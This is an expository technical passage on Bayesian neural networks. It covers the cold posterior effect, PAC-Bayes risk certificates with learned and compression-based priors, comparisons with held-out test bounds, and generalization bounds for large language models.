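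For mean-field methods, there is a better argument that the approximation causes the cold posterior effect. In linear regression, cooling multiplies every variance in the mean-field Q by T and leaves the means unchanged. In the example with two weights, the variance for familiar inputs was 0.02 instead of 0.01, so T = 0.5 corrects it exactly. With 1,024 weights, the best T is about 0.011. The prior and likelihood are correct in these examples, and there is no augmentation, so the approximation alone produces the effect.

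The same correction makes predictions for unfamiliar inputs worse. In the two-weight example, mean-field variance for those inputs was 50 times too small, and correcting it would take T = 50. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern on standard regression datasets, using models whose exact posterior they could compute. A T below 1 always matched the exact predictions best on ordinary test data, while data from outside the training range always needed a higher T, often above 1. A clinic that tunes T on its usual patients may therefore get a network that is too confident about unusual ones.

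### Four priors, seven methods and eight powers of ten

If the prior were the main cause of the effect, changing it should change how much cooling helps, whatever the method of inference. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested this without data augmentation in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. They compared a Gaussian prior with Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, which allow more large weights. They also varied T from 1 to 10⁻⁷ and ran every combination with three random seeds.

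Their seven methods include two mean-field methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON. A third is a Laplace approximation, which they combined only with the priors that their software supported. The other four train a group of networks, called particles, together. Each particle moves towards settings with high posterior probability, while a repulsive force keeps the particles apart. Two of these methods, Stein variational gradient descent and Wasserstein gradient descent, apply the repulsion to the weights. The other two are versions of the same algorithms that apply it to the predictions, since two networks can have very different weights and still predict the same thing.

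The choice of prior made almost no difference. For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the different priors largely overlapped across the temperature range. On some other measures, the results differed slightly between priors, for example with Wasserstein gradient descent on FashionMNIST, but much less than they differed between methods.

The method of inference mattered far more:

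| Method | Effect of cooling | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, IVON | Large improvement | Weakest, even at the best T |
| Laplace approximation | Varied between datasets and measures | Good NLL, poor ECE |
| Particles, repulsion between weights | Little effect | Often as good as SGD or better |
| Particles, repulsion between predictions | Slight improvement | Often as good as SGD or better |

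This fits the explanation that mean-field methods overstate the uncertainty of ordinary predictions, though Odgers and Fortuin worked on both papers and the experiment had no exact posterior for comparison. At T = 10⁻⁷, a mean-field Q is so narrow that the networks drawn from it are practically identical. If it predicts better there than at T = 1, the weight uncertainty learned at T = 1 made predictions worse overall. Particle methods may depend less on T because a small group of networks sits near the peaks of the posterior at any temperature.

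Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the method first, then tuning T on validation data, and only then spending time on the choice between simple priors. Their results don't show that priors are unimportant in general, because they kept each prior's settings fixed and did not test priors designed for a particular architecture or for the functions a network computes. IVON's poor results are surprising, since Shen and colleagues had found it better than SGD on CIFAR-10. Cheng and colleagues tried only two learning rates for IVON and chose settings by accuracy, which may have hurt the other measures. The 18-layer network also normally includes batch normalisation, which does not suit IVON.

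### When no setting of the weights is right

As Andrés Masegosa argued in 2020, even perfect inference would not always give the best averaged predictions. The ELBO includes the average log-likelihood of individual networks, but model averaging should be judged by the log-likelihood of the averaged prediction. The ELBO therefore omits what averaging gains when the networks disagree.

Suppose that half of all patients with a certain finding have a disease, but the model has only two settings, one that gives these patients a 20% probability of disease and one that gives them 75%. The first has an average NLL of 0.92 and the second 0.84. After 100 such patients, half of them ill, the second setting has nearly 3,000 times the posterior weight of the first, and the ratio grows with more data. The Bayesian prediction is therefore 75%. An average that gave the first setting a weight of 45% would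 predict the correct 50%, with an NLL of 0.69.

Concentrating on one setting of the weights would not have harmed predictions if that setting had been correct. The harm comes from misspecification, meaning that no setting describes the source of the data. Masegosa derived alternative objectives that reward disagreement between networks and showed that the resulting averages can predict better than the exact posterior when the model is misspecified. This result may help explain the success of deep ensembles.

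It does not explain cold posteriors. In the example, cooling would make the 75% prediction even more dominant, while a very warm posterior, with T around 100, would come close to the right answer. Wenzel and colleagues likewise consider Masegosa's posteriors a promising target but not a full explanation of their finding. Before the cold posterior effect was known, statisticians who studied misspecified models had mostly recommended temperatures above 1.

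### Temperature in PAC-Bayes bounds

In the linear PAC-Bayes bound, the strength of the KL term is a free choice, and Bayes' rule corresponds to just one value of it. Pitas and Arbel argue that this makes the cold posterior effect less mysterious. With networks drawn from Q, and with the loss measured by NLL, their bound is

average NLL on new cases ≤ average NLL on training cases + (T/n) × ( KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ) + M )

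Here M is the moment term, which measures how far the training loss of networks drawn from the prior can fall below their true loss. Lowering T gives the KL divergence less weight, but M grows at least fast enough that its own contribution to the bound does not shrink. The bound is lowest where these effects balance, which need not be at T = 1, the value that gives the ELBO, when data is limited.

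To test the idea, they placed a Gaussian of equal width in every direction around the weights of trained networks. On three regression datasets and MNIST, the bound rose and fell with temperature much as the test NLL did. They rescaled both curves, so the agreement is in shape, not level.

The bound can't be used to choose T in a real application, because M depends on the unknown source of the data. Pitas and Arbel call it an oracle bound for this reason. They estimated some of its terms by sampling and didn't allow for the error in those estimates. The bound also applies to the average loss of individual networks, so it doesn't include the benefit of averaging their predictions, which Masegosa's argument depends on.

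One can replace M with a worst-case value that requires no knowledge of the source, as in the bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. For a loss between 0 and 1, the best temperature is then

T = √( n / (8 × (KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ))) )

The best T is below 1 only if the KL divergence is more than about an eighth of the number of training cases. The digit classifier of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues barely meets this condition, with T = 0.95. If the loss is instead an NLL capped at 11.5, the best T is 11.5 times as high, or about 11. Computable bounds therefore tend to favour warm posteriors, while experiments with mean-field networks favour cold ones. The bounds must hold for even the least favourable source of data, and ordinary image collections are much easier.

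## Training a network to minimise its own error bound

The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every Q at once, so an engineer can search for the Q with the lowest bound. This bound is called a risk certificate, and the randomised predictor's true error rate is below it with a stated probability. The certificate is low only if Q makes few training errors and stays close to P, and these aims usually conflict.

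### Adding noise to a trained network

In *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), Langford and Caruana built such a Q from a trained network by increasing the noise on one weight at a time until the training error rose by a fixed amount, such as one percentage point. Adding all the noise at once usually raised the error by more than that, so they reduced the noise by a common factor until the total rise was the same fixed amount. This gave a mean-field Gaussian centred on the trained weights, wide for weights that hardly affected the predictions and narrow for the others. The prior P was a Gaussian centred on zero, with the same width for every weight.

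They tested the method on an artificial problem with 100 training cases and on 200 records from a census dataset. Although the networks had only two hidden units, the best bounds on the error rate for networks with fixed weights were far above 100%, and therefore vacuous. The bounds for networks with noisy weights were two to three orders of magnitude lower and were not vacuous. On the census data, the noise typically raised the true error rate by only about half a percentage point.

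Testing one weight at a time does not work for large networks. In a network with a million weights, adding noise to any one of them usually has a negligible effect on the training error, so the test cannot show which weights matter.

### Certificates for networks with more weights than data

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) replaced the weight-by-weight search with gradient descent on the bound. They trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.

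They first trained each network with SGD until it made almost no training errors. They then put a Gaussian around every weight and ran 200,000 more updates, each on the whole training set, to minimise the square-root form of the bound. The training loss was the two-class NLL, scaled so that it is never smaller than the 0-1 loss. The updates changed the means and widths of Q, and also the width of P. To allow for the change in P, they fixed an infinite list of possible widths beforehand and gave the j-th width a share of δ proportional to 1/j². Choosing the 370th width, for example, adds about 12 nats to the bound, which is small compared with a KL divergence of several thousand.

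Centring P on the random starting weights gave much better bounds than centring it on zero. A prior centred on zero gives equal density to all the copies of a network that differ only in the order of their hidden units, so singling out one of them adds to the KL divergence. Random starting weights are already closer to some copies than to others, and training probably does not undo most of that. The starting weights are drawn before training, so they do not depend on the data.

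The certificates ranged from 16.1% to 22.3% at 96.5% confidence, while bounds from held-out images were around 3%. In the best case, a network with 471,000 weights had a KL divergence of 5,144 nats, or about 0.01 nats per weight, so most of its weights could stay almost as uncertain as under P.

Earlier bounds for such networks were vacuous, so a limit of 16% is an improvement, even though the error rate is 3%. Many of the earlier bounds depended on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that networks of a given design can label in every possible way. These bounds are vacuous until there are more training examples than the VC dimension, which is usually at least the number of weights. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a first layer of 72 hidden units has 56,448 weights, more than the 55,000 training images. Other bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of their number,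 and many theorists believed that these explained why large networks predict well. Dziugaite and Roy computed one of the best such bounds for a network trained with SGD, and it became vacuous before the first pass through the data ended.

Any satisfactory bound also has to distinguish learning from memorising. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had recently shown that ordinary networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, so a bound that depends only on the network's design and its training error cannot make this distinction. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, its training error fell to 0.7%, but it was wrong on 50.8% of the test images. Its KL divergence was about 201,000 nats, 39 times that of the best network trained on true labels, and the bound was vacuous. (Optimisation had not found the best Q even then. Returning to P would have brought the KL divergence to zero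 and the certificate close to 50%.)

Dziugaite and Roy concluded that SGD had found weights surrounded by a large region of settings that predict almost equally well, as Hinton and van Camp's argument about short messages would suggest. The experiments do not explain why SGD ends up in such regions, or account for most of the gap between 3% and 16%.

### PAC-Bayes with Backprop

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues extended the approach to all ten MNIST digits and to CIFAR-10. Their method, PAC-Bayes with Backprop, starts Q at P. Its updates differ from those of Bayes by Backprop only in the objective.

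They compared three objectives derived from PAC-Bayes bounds. Two were the square-root and quadratic forms. The third came from a bound that Niklas Thiemann and colleagues published in 2017. With K again standing for the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes theorem, it is

training loss / (1 − λ/2) + K / ( λ(1 − λ/2) )

Unlike the linear bound, this bound holds simultaneously for every λ between 0 and 2, so training can alternate between improving Q and λ. At λ = 1, it equals twice the sum of the training loss and K. All three objectives require a loss between 0 and 1, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues divided their capped NLL by its maximum, 11.5.

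They then calculated the certificate for the 0-1 loss by inverting the kl twice, first to bound the training error of Q using 150,000 sampled networks, then to bound its true error. Running that many networks on 60,000 images takes 9 billion predictions. *A Note on the Efficient Evaluation of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Biggs, 2022) proposes an alternative that reduces the computation by a factor of about the size of the dataset.

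Certificates can also replace a validation set when choosing settings such as the learning rate. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training images, settings with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors for the randomised predictor. Dividing δ among the priors tried loosens the certificates very little. With 30,000 images, 42 million combinations of settings would add only 0.0006 to K.

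### Learning the prior from part of the data

With a prior centred on random weights, Q has to move a long way before the network can recognise anything. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore also used data-dependent priors. They trained an ordinary network on half of the training images and centred P on its weights. They then trained Q on all the images but computed the certificate only on the half not used to train P. This is valid because only P has to be independent of the images used to compute the certificate.

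The table shows results for the quadratic objective and for Bayes by Backprop with a weight of 0.1 on the KL term. The certificates and test errors are for the randomised predictor. The MNIST network is a small four-layer convolutional network.

| Network and prior | Quadratic: certificate | Quadratic: test error | Bayes by Backprop: certificate | Bayes by Backprop: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
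| MNIST, random prior | 21.7% | 5.1% | 36.5% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, prior learned on 50% of the data | 1.55% | 1.04% | 5.4% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, prior learned on 70% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 55.7% | 14.1% |

With the learned prior, training on the quadratic objective gives a certified error bound on MNIST that is only half a percentage point above the test error. KL(Q||P) is a few nats, less than the 9.5 nats from the log(2√n/δ) term and far less than the 8,300 nats for the digit classifier.

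In 2018 Dziugaite and Roy learned P from the same images they used for the certificate, relying on differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence the result. One of their classifiers had a certificate of 21% and a test error of 12%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later used the same network design but split the data instead, and got a certificate of 2.8% and a test error of 2.0%.

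The KL divergence is so small because most of the learning happens before Q is trained. The network at the centre of the learned MNIST prior already had a test error of 1.04%, the same as the final randomised predictor. On CIFAR-10, training Q reduced the error only from 14.9% to 14.6%. García-Pérez and colleagues argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10 the procedure amounts to a more complicated way of training on one part of the data and testing on the rest.

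Training the prior on more data improves it but leaves fewer images for computing the certificate. For the 15-layer network, increasing the prior's share of the data from 50% to 70% lowered the certificate from 21.7% to 18.1%, although only 15,000 images remained to compute it. The test error also fell, from 16.7% to 14.6%. Learned priors overfitted easily, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used dropout when training them. They did not need it for Q, which showed no sign of overfitting even after 1,000 passes through the data.

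The square-root objective gave an even lower certificate for this network, 16.7%, with a test error of 14.8%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute such results to the square-root form being tighter for losses above 25%, but this network's error rate was well below that. A more likely reason is that the square root rises steeply when the KL divergence is small, which keeps Q close to P, and staying close lowers the certificate when P is already good. The divergence was only about 5 nats with the square-root objective, compared with about 42 with the quadratic one.

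### When a lower certificate means more errors

On CIFAR-10, Bayes by Backprop produced a classifier with a test error half a percentage point lower than the quadratic objective did. However, the KL divergence between Q and P was about 7,200 nats instead of 42, and the certificate was 55.7% instead of 18.1%. Both certificates are valid, so a classifier with a higher certificate can still be the more accurate one.

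The conflict is greater with a random prior on MNIST. Choosing by certificate would mean picking the classifier with an error bound of 21.7% over the one with a bound of 36.5%, although the first makes more than three times as many errors on the test images. Certificates are therefore a poor way to compare classifiers trained with different objectives, even though they worked well for choosing settings when the objective was fixed.

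Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also weakened the KL penalty in the quadratic objective at least a thousandfold. On MNIST with a random prior, the test error fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, but the certificate, which still includes the full KL penalty, rose from 21.7% to 28.2%. Replacing Gaussian distributions with Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, made no consistent difference.

A certificate limits only the average error. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues briefly examined uncertainty about single cases by drawing 100 networks from Q and looking at the MNIST digits on which these networks disagreed most. The digits looked odd enough to confuse a person. The researchers consider this promising but say it needs more experiments.

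### Optimising the bound on the error rate itself

The quadratic and square-root formulas are easy to differentiate, but they misjudge how much a lower training error is worth. García-Pérez and colleagues avoid this by differentiating the inverted kl directly. If p is the training error and q the certificate, small changes are related by

change in q = ( a × change in p + change in K ) / b

where a = log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) − log(p/q) and b = (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q.

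For the digit classifier, the training error p is 9.5% and the certificate q is 31.5%, so a is 1.48 and b is 1.02. Reducing the training error by one percentage point would lower the certificate by about 1.45 points if the KL divergence stayed the same. With 60,000 images, that reduction still lowers the certificate if it adds less than about 890 nats to the KL divergence. With the quadratic formula, the limit is only about 470 nats, so training with it keeps Q too close to P.

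García-Pérez and colleagues also improve the quadratic formula by replacing K with K(1 − p):

(√(p + K(1 − p)/2) + √(K(1 − p)/2))²

This lowers the limit for the digit classifier from 44.7% to 41.9%, still far above the 31.5% from inverting the kl.

Training on the NLL instead of the 0-1 loss causes another distortion. When the digit classifier's training error was 0.095, its rescaled NLL was only 0.028, so an objective based on the NLL puts too little weight on avoiding errors. García-Pérez and colleagues found that the two losses stay roughly proportional during training, so they estimate the ratio of 0-1 loss to NLL from running averages and multiply the NLL by it. They describe this as optimising the bound on the 0-1 loss. The gradient still comes from the NLL, but its weight relative to the KL term now reflects the error rate.

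The experiments tested the changes on MNIST with random priors and the same fully connected design as the digit classifier. The figures in the second column are averages over ten runs.

| Objective | Certificate, trained on NLL | Certificate, corrected for 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 42.5% | 34.5% |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | 33.5% | 32.9% |
| Inverted kl | 35.6% | 32.5% |

When they also tuned a multiplier on the KL term, all three objectives reached 31.5%. Their theory predicts this, because the right multiplier can correct the balance between the two gradients in any of the formulas. A better formula therefore mainly saves tuning. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already obtained 31.5% in 2021 with the quadratic objective, the same design and no correction. García-Pérez and colleagues got 42.5% with nominally the same objective, so other training settings evidently matter as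 much as the formula.

On CIFAR-10, their lowest certificate with a random prior was 73.8%, from a four-layer network with 9,946 weights. Random guessing among the ten classes would be wrong 90% of the time, so the certificate proves that the network learned something. But the network is a poor classifier, with an upper limit of 58.7% on its training error. The certificates for deeper networks were vacuous because training left Q at P, with a KL divergence of zero. Any improvement in fit would have increased the bound's KL term by more than it reduced the error term.

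García-Pérez and colleagues initially presented these as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but bounds with learned priors had already appeared in 2021. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor (2026), in *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks*, claim only the first bounds on the 0-1 loss that do not depend on data-dependent priors. This narrower claim also seems to be wrong, because Sanae Lotfi and colleagues published non-vacuous CIFAR-10 bounds with data-independent priors in 2022, using networks they had compressed to a short description.

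García-Pérez and colleagues themselves consider it very unlikely that PAC-Bayes theory in its current form will show why deep learning works so well. The KL penalty grows with the number of weights, even when the network's behaviour depends on far fewer combinations of them.

### How much do independent weights cost?

All the certificates for large networks above use a mean-field Q. Dziugaite and Roy suspected that this made their bounds looser, because weights that depend strongly on one another can tolerate little independent noise. *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues, 2023) tested this by estimating the bound that the best possible Q would achieve.

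Ujváry and colleagues used the bound of Thiemann and colleagues with λ = 1. If Q can be any distribution, the Gibbs posterior with n times the training loss in its exponent minimises this bound. The training loss is again a capped and rescaled NLL. Ujváry and colleagues sampled from this posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, running four chains of 5,000 samples for each task.

A certificate also requires KL(Q||P), which samples alone do not reveal. To estimate it, they multiplied the training loss in the exponent by a number β and sampled at several values of β. At β = 0 the samples come from P, and at β = 1 they come from the Gibbs posterior. In between, the average loss falls as the data gain influence. The KL divergence follows from this curve:

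KL(Q||P) = area under the curve of n × average loss from β = 0 to 1 − n × average loss at β = 1

If the loss did not fall, the area would equal the final value and the KL divergence would be zero. A steep fall near β = 0 followed by a long flat stretch gives a small divergence, because a little influence from the data is enough to find good weights. Ujváry and colleagues used a method that slightly overestimates the area, so the resulting error raises the certificates.

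The table compares the estimated optimum with mean-field training on three versions of MNIST. All priors were independent of the data. The first task is to tell odd digits from even ones, and the other two use all ten digits.

| Task | Weights | Mean-field: certificate | Mean-field: test error | Gibbs posterior: certificate | Gibbs posterior: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 15,742 | 16.4% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
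| Ten digits, 14 by 14 pixels | 43,018 | 23.8% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 7.2% |
| Ten digits, full size | 118,282 | 20.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 6.9% |

The certificates improve by 3 to 6 percentage points. The gap in the last row may be larger, because *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations* (Ujváry, 2023) also reports a mean-field certificate of 22.9% for that task.

The improvement comes from better predictions. On the odd-or-even task, the certificate is about 7 percentage points above the test error for both kinds of Q, and on the other two tasks the difference is slightly larger for the Gibbs posterior. The Gibbs posterior is further from P than the mean-field Q is, but its dependent weights reduce the training error by more than the extra KL divergence adds to the bound.

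The mean-field certificate also did not improve with more data on the odd-or-even task. When the training set doubled, it went from 16.0% to 16.4%, while the Gibbs posterior's certificate fell from 13.4% to 10.8%.

The figures for the Gibbs posterior are estimates, not strict certificates. They assume that the chains had converged and that widely spaced samples were practically independent, and no test can fully confirm either assumption. A more cautious calculation, which does not require the samples to come from the exact Gibbs posterior, gave 11.8%, 19.2% and 18.8%, all still lower than the mean-field certificates. The true gap could also be larger than the table shows. The Gibbs posterior should come close to minimising the bound on the NLL, but in several cases its estimated bound was higher than the one for mean-field training. Ujváry suspects that the method considerably overestimated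 the KL divergence.

Some earlier theory was more favourable to simple distributions. In *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (2015), Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin proved that, under suitable conditions, a variational approximation approaches the best possible prediction at the same rate as the Gibbs posterior, and they recommended variational methods as the default. The theorem does not conflict with these experiments, because two methods can improve at the same rate, as data accumulate, and still differ by several percentage points at 60,000 images.

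The size of the network may matter more than the shape of Q. Ujváry's mean-field certificate for full-size MNIST was 20.7% or 22.9%, compared with 31.5% for the digit classifier, which has about seven times as many weights. Her explanation is that each weight in a smaller network can vary more for the same total KL divergence. The prior matters most, since learning it on half of the data lowered the convolutional MNIST network's mean-field certificate from 21.7% to 1.55%.

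## Certificates against held-out tests, and bounds for larger models

A hospital can count a network's mistakes on labelled cases kept out of training and use the count to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. This requires no PAC-Bayes theory, so a risk certificate is worth computing only if it adds something to the held-out test.

### The held-out bound

Suppose an engineer finishes training a network without using n of the labelled cases. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those cases,

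kl(observed error || true error) ≤ log(1/δ) / n

Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, call this the Chernoff test set bound. It looks like the PAC-Bayes theorem without KL(Q||P) or the 2√n inside the logarithm. It needs no prior or random weights.

The best CIFAR-10 certificate of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues was 16.7%, for a 15-layer network whose prior they had trained on 70% of the images. They could instead have used the other 15,000 images as a test set for the network at the centre of the prior. They do not report that bound, but their figures are enough to estimate it. That network misclassified 14.9% of the official test images, and its error on the 15,000 was probably similar. With δ = 0.025, the right-hand side is 3.69/15,000, or 0.00025, and inverting the kl gives a bound of 15.7%.

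The ordinary network therefore gets a better bound than the randomised predictor that further training produced. The randomised predictor made slightly fewer errors on the test images (14.8%), but its bound includes about 5 nats of KL divergence and another 9.2 from log(2√n/δ), while the corresponding term in the held-out bound is only 3.7. The published certificate may even be slightly too low, since putting the published training error and KL divergence into the theorem with n = 15,000 gives about 17.1%. Using exact binomial probabilities instead of the kl formula lowers the held-out bound to about 15.5%.

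García-Pérez and colleagues left learned priors out of their experiments because, on tasks like CIFAR-10, they see the method as equivalent to a held-out test. That is a fair description of the 15-layer network, but not of every network in the study. For a 9-layer network with a prior trained on half of the images, training Q with one of the objectives reduced the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%. Its certificate was 37.3%, however, while the calculation above gives the prior's network a held-out bound of about 25.9%. Someone choosing by the bounds would therefore have kept the prior, even though training on the remaining images reduced the test error.

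Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) found similar results in their experiments in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. A simple held-out bound on the prior's network was at least as good as earlier certificates with learned priors.

### Using every case, and choosing between networks

A network learns nothing from the cases in its test set. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues hope for "self-certified learning", in which an algorithm trains on all the data and still outputs a useful bound. An engineer with a test set can retrain on all the data after the test, but the test-set bound covers only the earlier network. On CIFAR-10 the differences in test error were small. An ordinary 15-layer network trained on 95% of the images had an error of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the prior's network and between 14.4% and 14.8% for the randomised predictors trained on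 PAC-Bayes objectives. These predictors recovered part of the accuracy that the prior's network lost by training on fewer images.

Certificates can also replace a validation set, but so can a test set. Picking the best of M networks on the test set requires replacing log(1/δ) with log(M/δ) in the bound, which loosens it only slightly when the test set is large. With 1,000 candidates, the bound for the CIFAR-10 network would rise from 15.7% to 16.3%, still below the certificate.

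### Thirty labelled cases

The argument for training on every case is strongest when cases are scarce, as they are for a rare disease, but the details of the formulas also matter much more then. Suppose an engineer has 30 cases, trains a network on 12 of them, and finds one mistake on the other 18. With δ = 0.1, the exact binomial bound on the error rate is about 20% and the Chernoff bound is about 24%. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem gives about 35% even if the KL divergence is zero.

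Foong and colleagues investigated how good each kind of bound could be with so little data. They used artificial tasks with two classes and a single number as the input. To give every bound its best chance, they tuned the learning method, and the prior where there was one, on 80,000 of these tasks to make the average bound as low as possible. They then compared the bounds on 1,024 new tasks.

With 30 cases per task, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound was the loosest. Catoni's bound, with a prior learned on 12 of the cases, was slightly tighter than any Chernoff bound. The exact binomial bound, with 12 cases for training and 18 for testing, was the tightest of all. But the classifier with this guarantee had roughly twice the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes classifiers, which had learned from all 30 cases. With so few cases, someone may have to choose between the better guarantee and the better classifier.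 (Nobody with 30 patients has 80,000 similar tasks for tuning, so real PAC-Bayes bounds would probably be looser than these.)

Foong and colleagues also proved that replacing the kl in the standard proof with another convex function of the two error rates cannot give a bound that is tighter on average than the PAC-Bayes-kl bound would be without its 2√n. When Q equals P, this ideal version is the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the exact binomial one. They conclude that PAC-Bayes needs a new method of proof to compete with the best held-out bounds on small datasets.

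### Priors that favour short descriptions

A held-out test measures an error rate without explaining it. Lotfi and colleagues want bounds that help explain why large networks predict well. They argue that priors independent of the data are more informative for this purpose, because most of the learning has already happened once a prior has been fitted to data.

Their prior makes a network less probable the longer its shortest description is, with each extra bit halving the probability. If Q puts all its probability on one network, and a compressed file of l bits is enough to reconstruct that network, then

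KL(Q||P) ≤ l × log 2 + 2 log l

The second term accounts for marking where the file ends. By this formula, the 8,300 nats of the MNIST digit classifier correspond to a file of about 1.5 kilobytes. Since Q puts all its probability on a single network, the bound covers an ordinary classifier with fixed weights.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Zhou and colleagues obtained the first such bounds for networks of a practical size. They removed many of the weights from trained networks and stored the rest at low precision. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the bound on the error rate was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. They call their bounds far from tight, but estimate that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would have a sharp bound if it fitted into 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size they achieved. With ImageNet's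 1.28 million training images, the kl bound would then be about 32%.

Lotfi and colleagues compress the network during training instead of afterwards:

1. They draw random starting weights θ₀ and a fixed random matrix R. A computer can regenerate both from a short seed, so they add almost nothing to the description.
2. They set the weights to θ₀ + Rw and train only w, a list of numbers much shorter than the list of weights.
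3. They round each entry of w to one of a few values, which they also learn during training.
4. They encode the result so that common values take fewer bits than rare ones.

For example, if w has 5,000 entries, each taking one of seven possible values and 2 bits on average, the file is about 10,200 bits long, or 1.3 kilobytes, even though the network may have millions of weights. A longer w fits the training data better but makes the file longer, so Lotfi and colleagues look for the length of w that gives the lowest bound.

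| Dataset | Random guessing | Bound, data-independent prior | Bound, learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The 58.2% for CIFAR-10 is much better than the 73.8% that García-Pérez and colleagues later obtained with a Gaussian prior, but still far too high to help anyone decide whether to rely on the classifier. With learned priors, compression made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the certificate of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues was 16.7%.

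Lotfi and colleagues also found that the data-independent bounds respond to changes that affect how well networks learn. Shuffling the images' pixels made the networks less compressible and the bounds worse, while starting from a network trained on other images had the opposite effect. They conclude that compression alone can explain much of how networks generalise.

*Position* (2025), an audit of such measures, disputes this. Ordinary networks have almost no training error, but the compressed networks that achieve these bounds have a large one. The bound may therefore reflect how good the compression scheme is more than why the original network works. The audit also found that the KL divergence stayed almost the same as the training set grew, whereas a good measure should reflect how the learning problem changes with more data. These objections don't invalidate the bounds, but they weaken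 the case for treating a low bound as an explanation.

The bounds also do not apply to the original, uncompressed network. Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network*, extended compression bounds to it, for instance when its weight matrices are close to low-rank. Their theorems describe how fast the gap between training and test error shrinks as data accumulate, but do not give a percentage bound on the error of a particular network.

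### Language models

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its error rate is the share of tokens for which its most probable prediction is wrong. Even a perfect model would often be wrong, because most sentences can continue in several ways.

The tokens in a text are not independent, so the PAC-Bayes theorem does not apply to them directly. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated each document as one case. They trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 from scratch in compressed form, combining a short list w with low-rank matrices. The bound on its error rate for new documents was 96.4%, compared with 99.99% for guessing. To bound the NLL as well, they mixed the model's probabilities with a small share of random guessing, which caps the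 loss.

For GPT-2 trained in the normal way, the bound was vacuous. The compressed model was much worse than the normal one, with an average loss on held-out text of 10.5 bits per token instead of 4.35, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. Lotfi and colleagues report that larger models have better bounds, but between 124 million and 849 million weights, the bound on the loss fell only from 12.12 to 12.01 bits, and the bound on the error rate did not improve. They had tuned the larger models less.

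Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained far lower figures by bounding a different quantity. They keep every context in a collection of text fixed and bound how often the model would be wrong if the source of the text produced each next token again. Every token then counts as a case, and the tokens need not be independent, because the bound uses Azuma's inequality, a theorem about sequences. Their collection had 1.2 trillion tokens, enough to allow much larger descriptions, so they could use public versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models whose weights had only been rounded to 2 bits each.

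The error bound was 47.5% for the model with 7 billion weights, 47.9% for 13 billion and 58.3% for 70 billion. The largest model has the worst bound because its description is the longest. At 2 bits per weight, it takes 140 billion bits, which adds roughly 20 percentage points to the training error, compared with about 6 for the smallest model. People can download these rounded models, which write good text. The bounds were worse for the versions Meta trained further for conversation, which are closer to what most people use.

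The main weakness of these bounds is that they do not cover new contexts. After "The capital of France is", the source would produce the same token nearly every time, so a model that had memorised the text would do well. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is quite uncertain in most contexts, especially at the start of a sentence, so memorising is not enough for a good bound. Old contexts also matter most in some tasks, such as antibody design, where biologists often start from a known sequence and change parts of it. For a 94-million-weight model of antibody sequences, the bound on the error rate was 19.4%, compared with 96.6% for guessing.

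Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound the NLL over the same old contexts, and take account of how much the loss varies from token to token. Let C be the length of the description in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Leaving out some small terms, their bound is

NLL of the compressed model ≤ training NLL of the original + C log V + Σ√C + √(2C) + increase in NLL from rounding

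where V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures the variation in the loss. Earlier token-level bounds had √C in place of C in the main term, which is much larger when C is small. For a typical model with 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, Finzi and colleagues estimate that the additions come to about 1.8 nats, on top of a training NLL of about 2. In terms of perplexity, the training figure is about 7 and the bound about 45, while guessing among 50,000 tokens would score 50,000.

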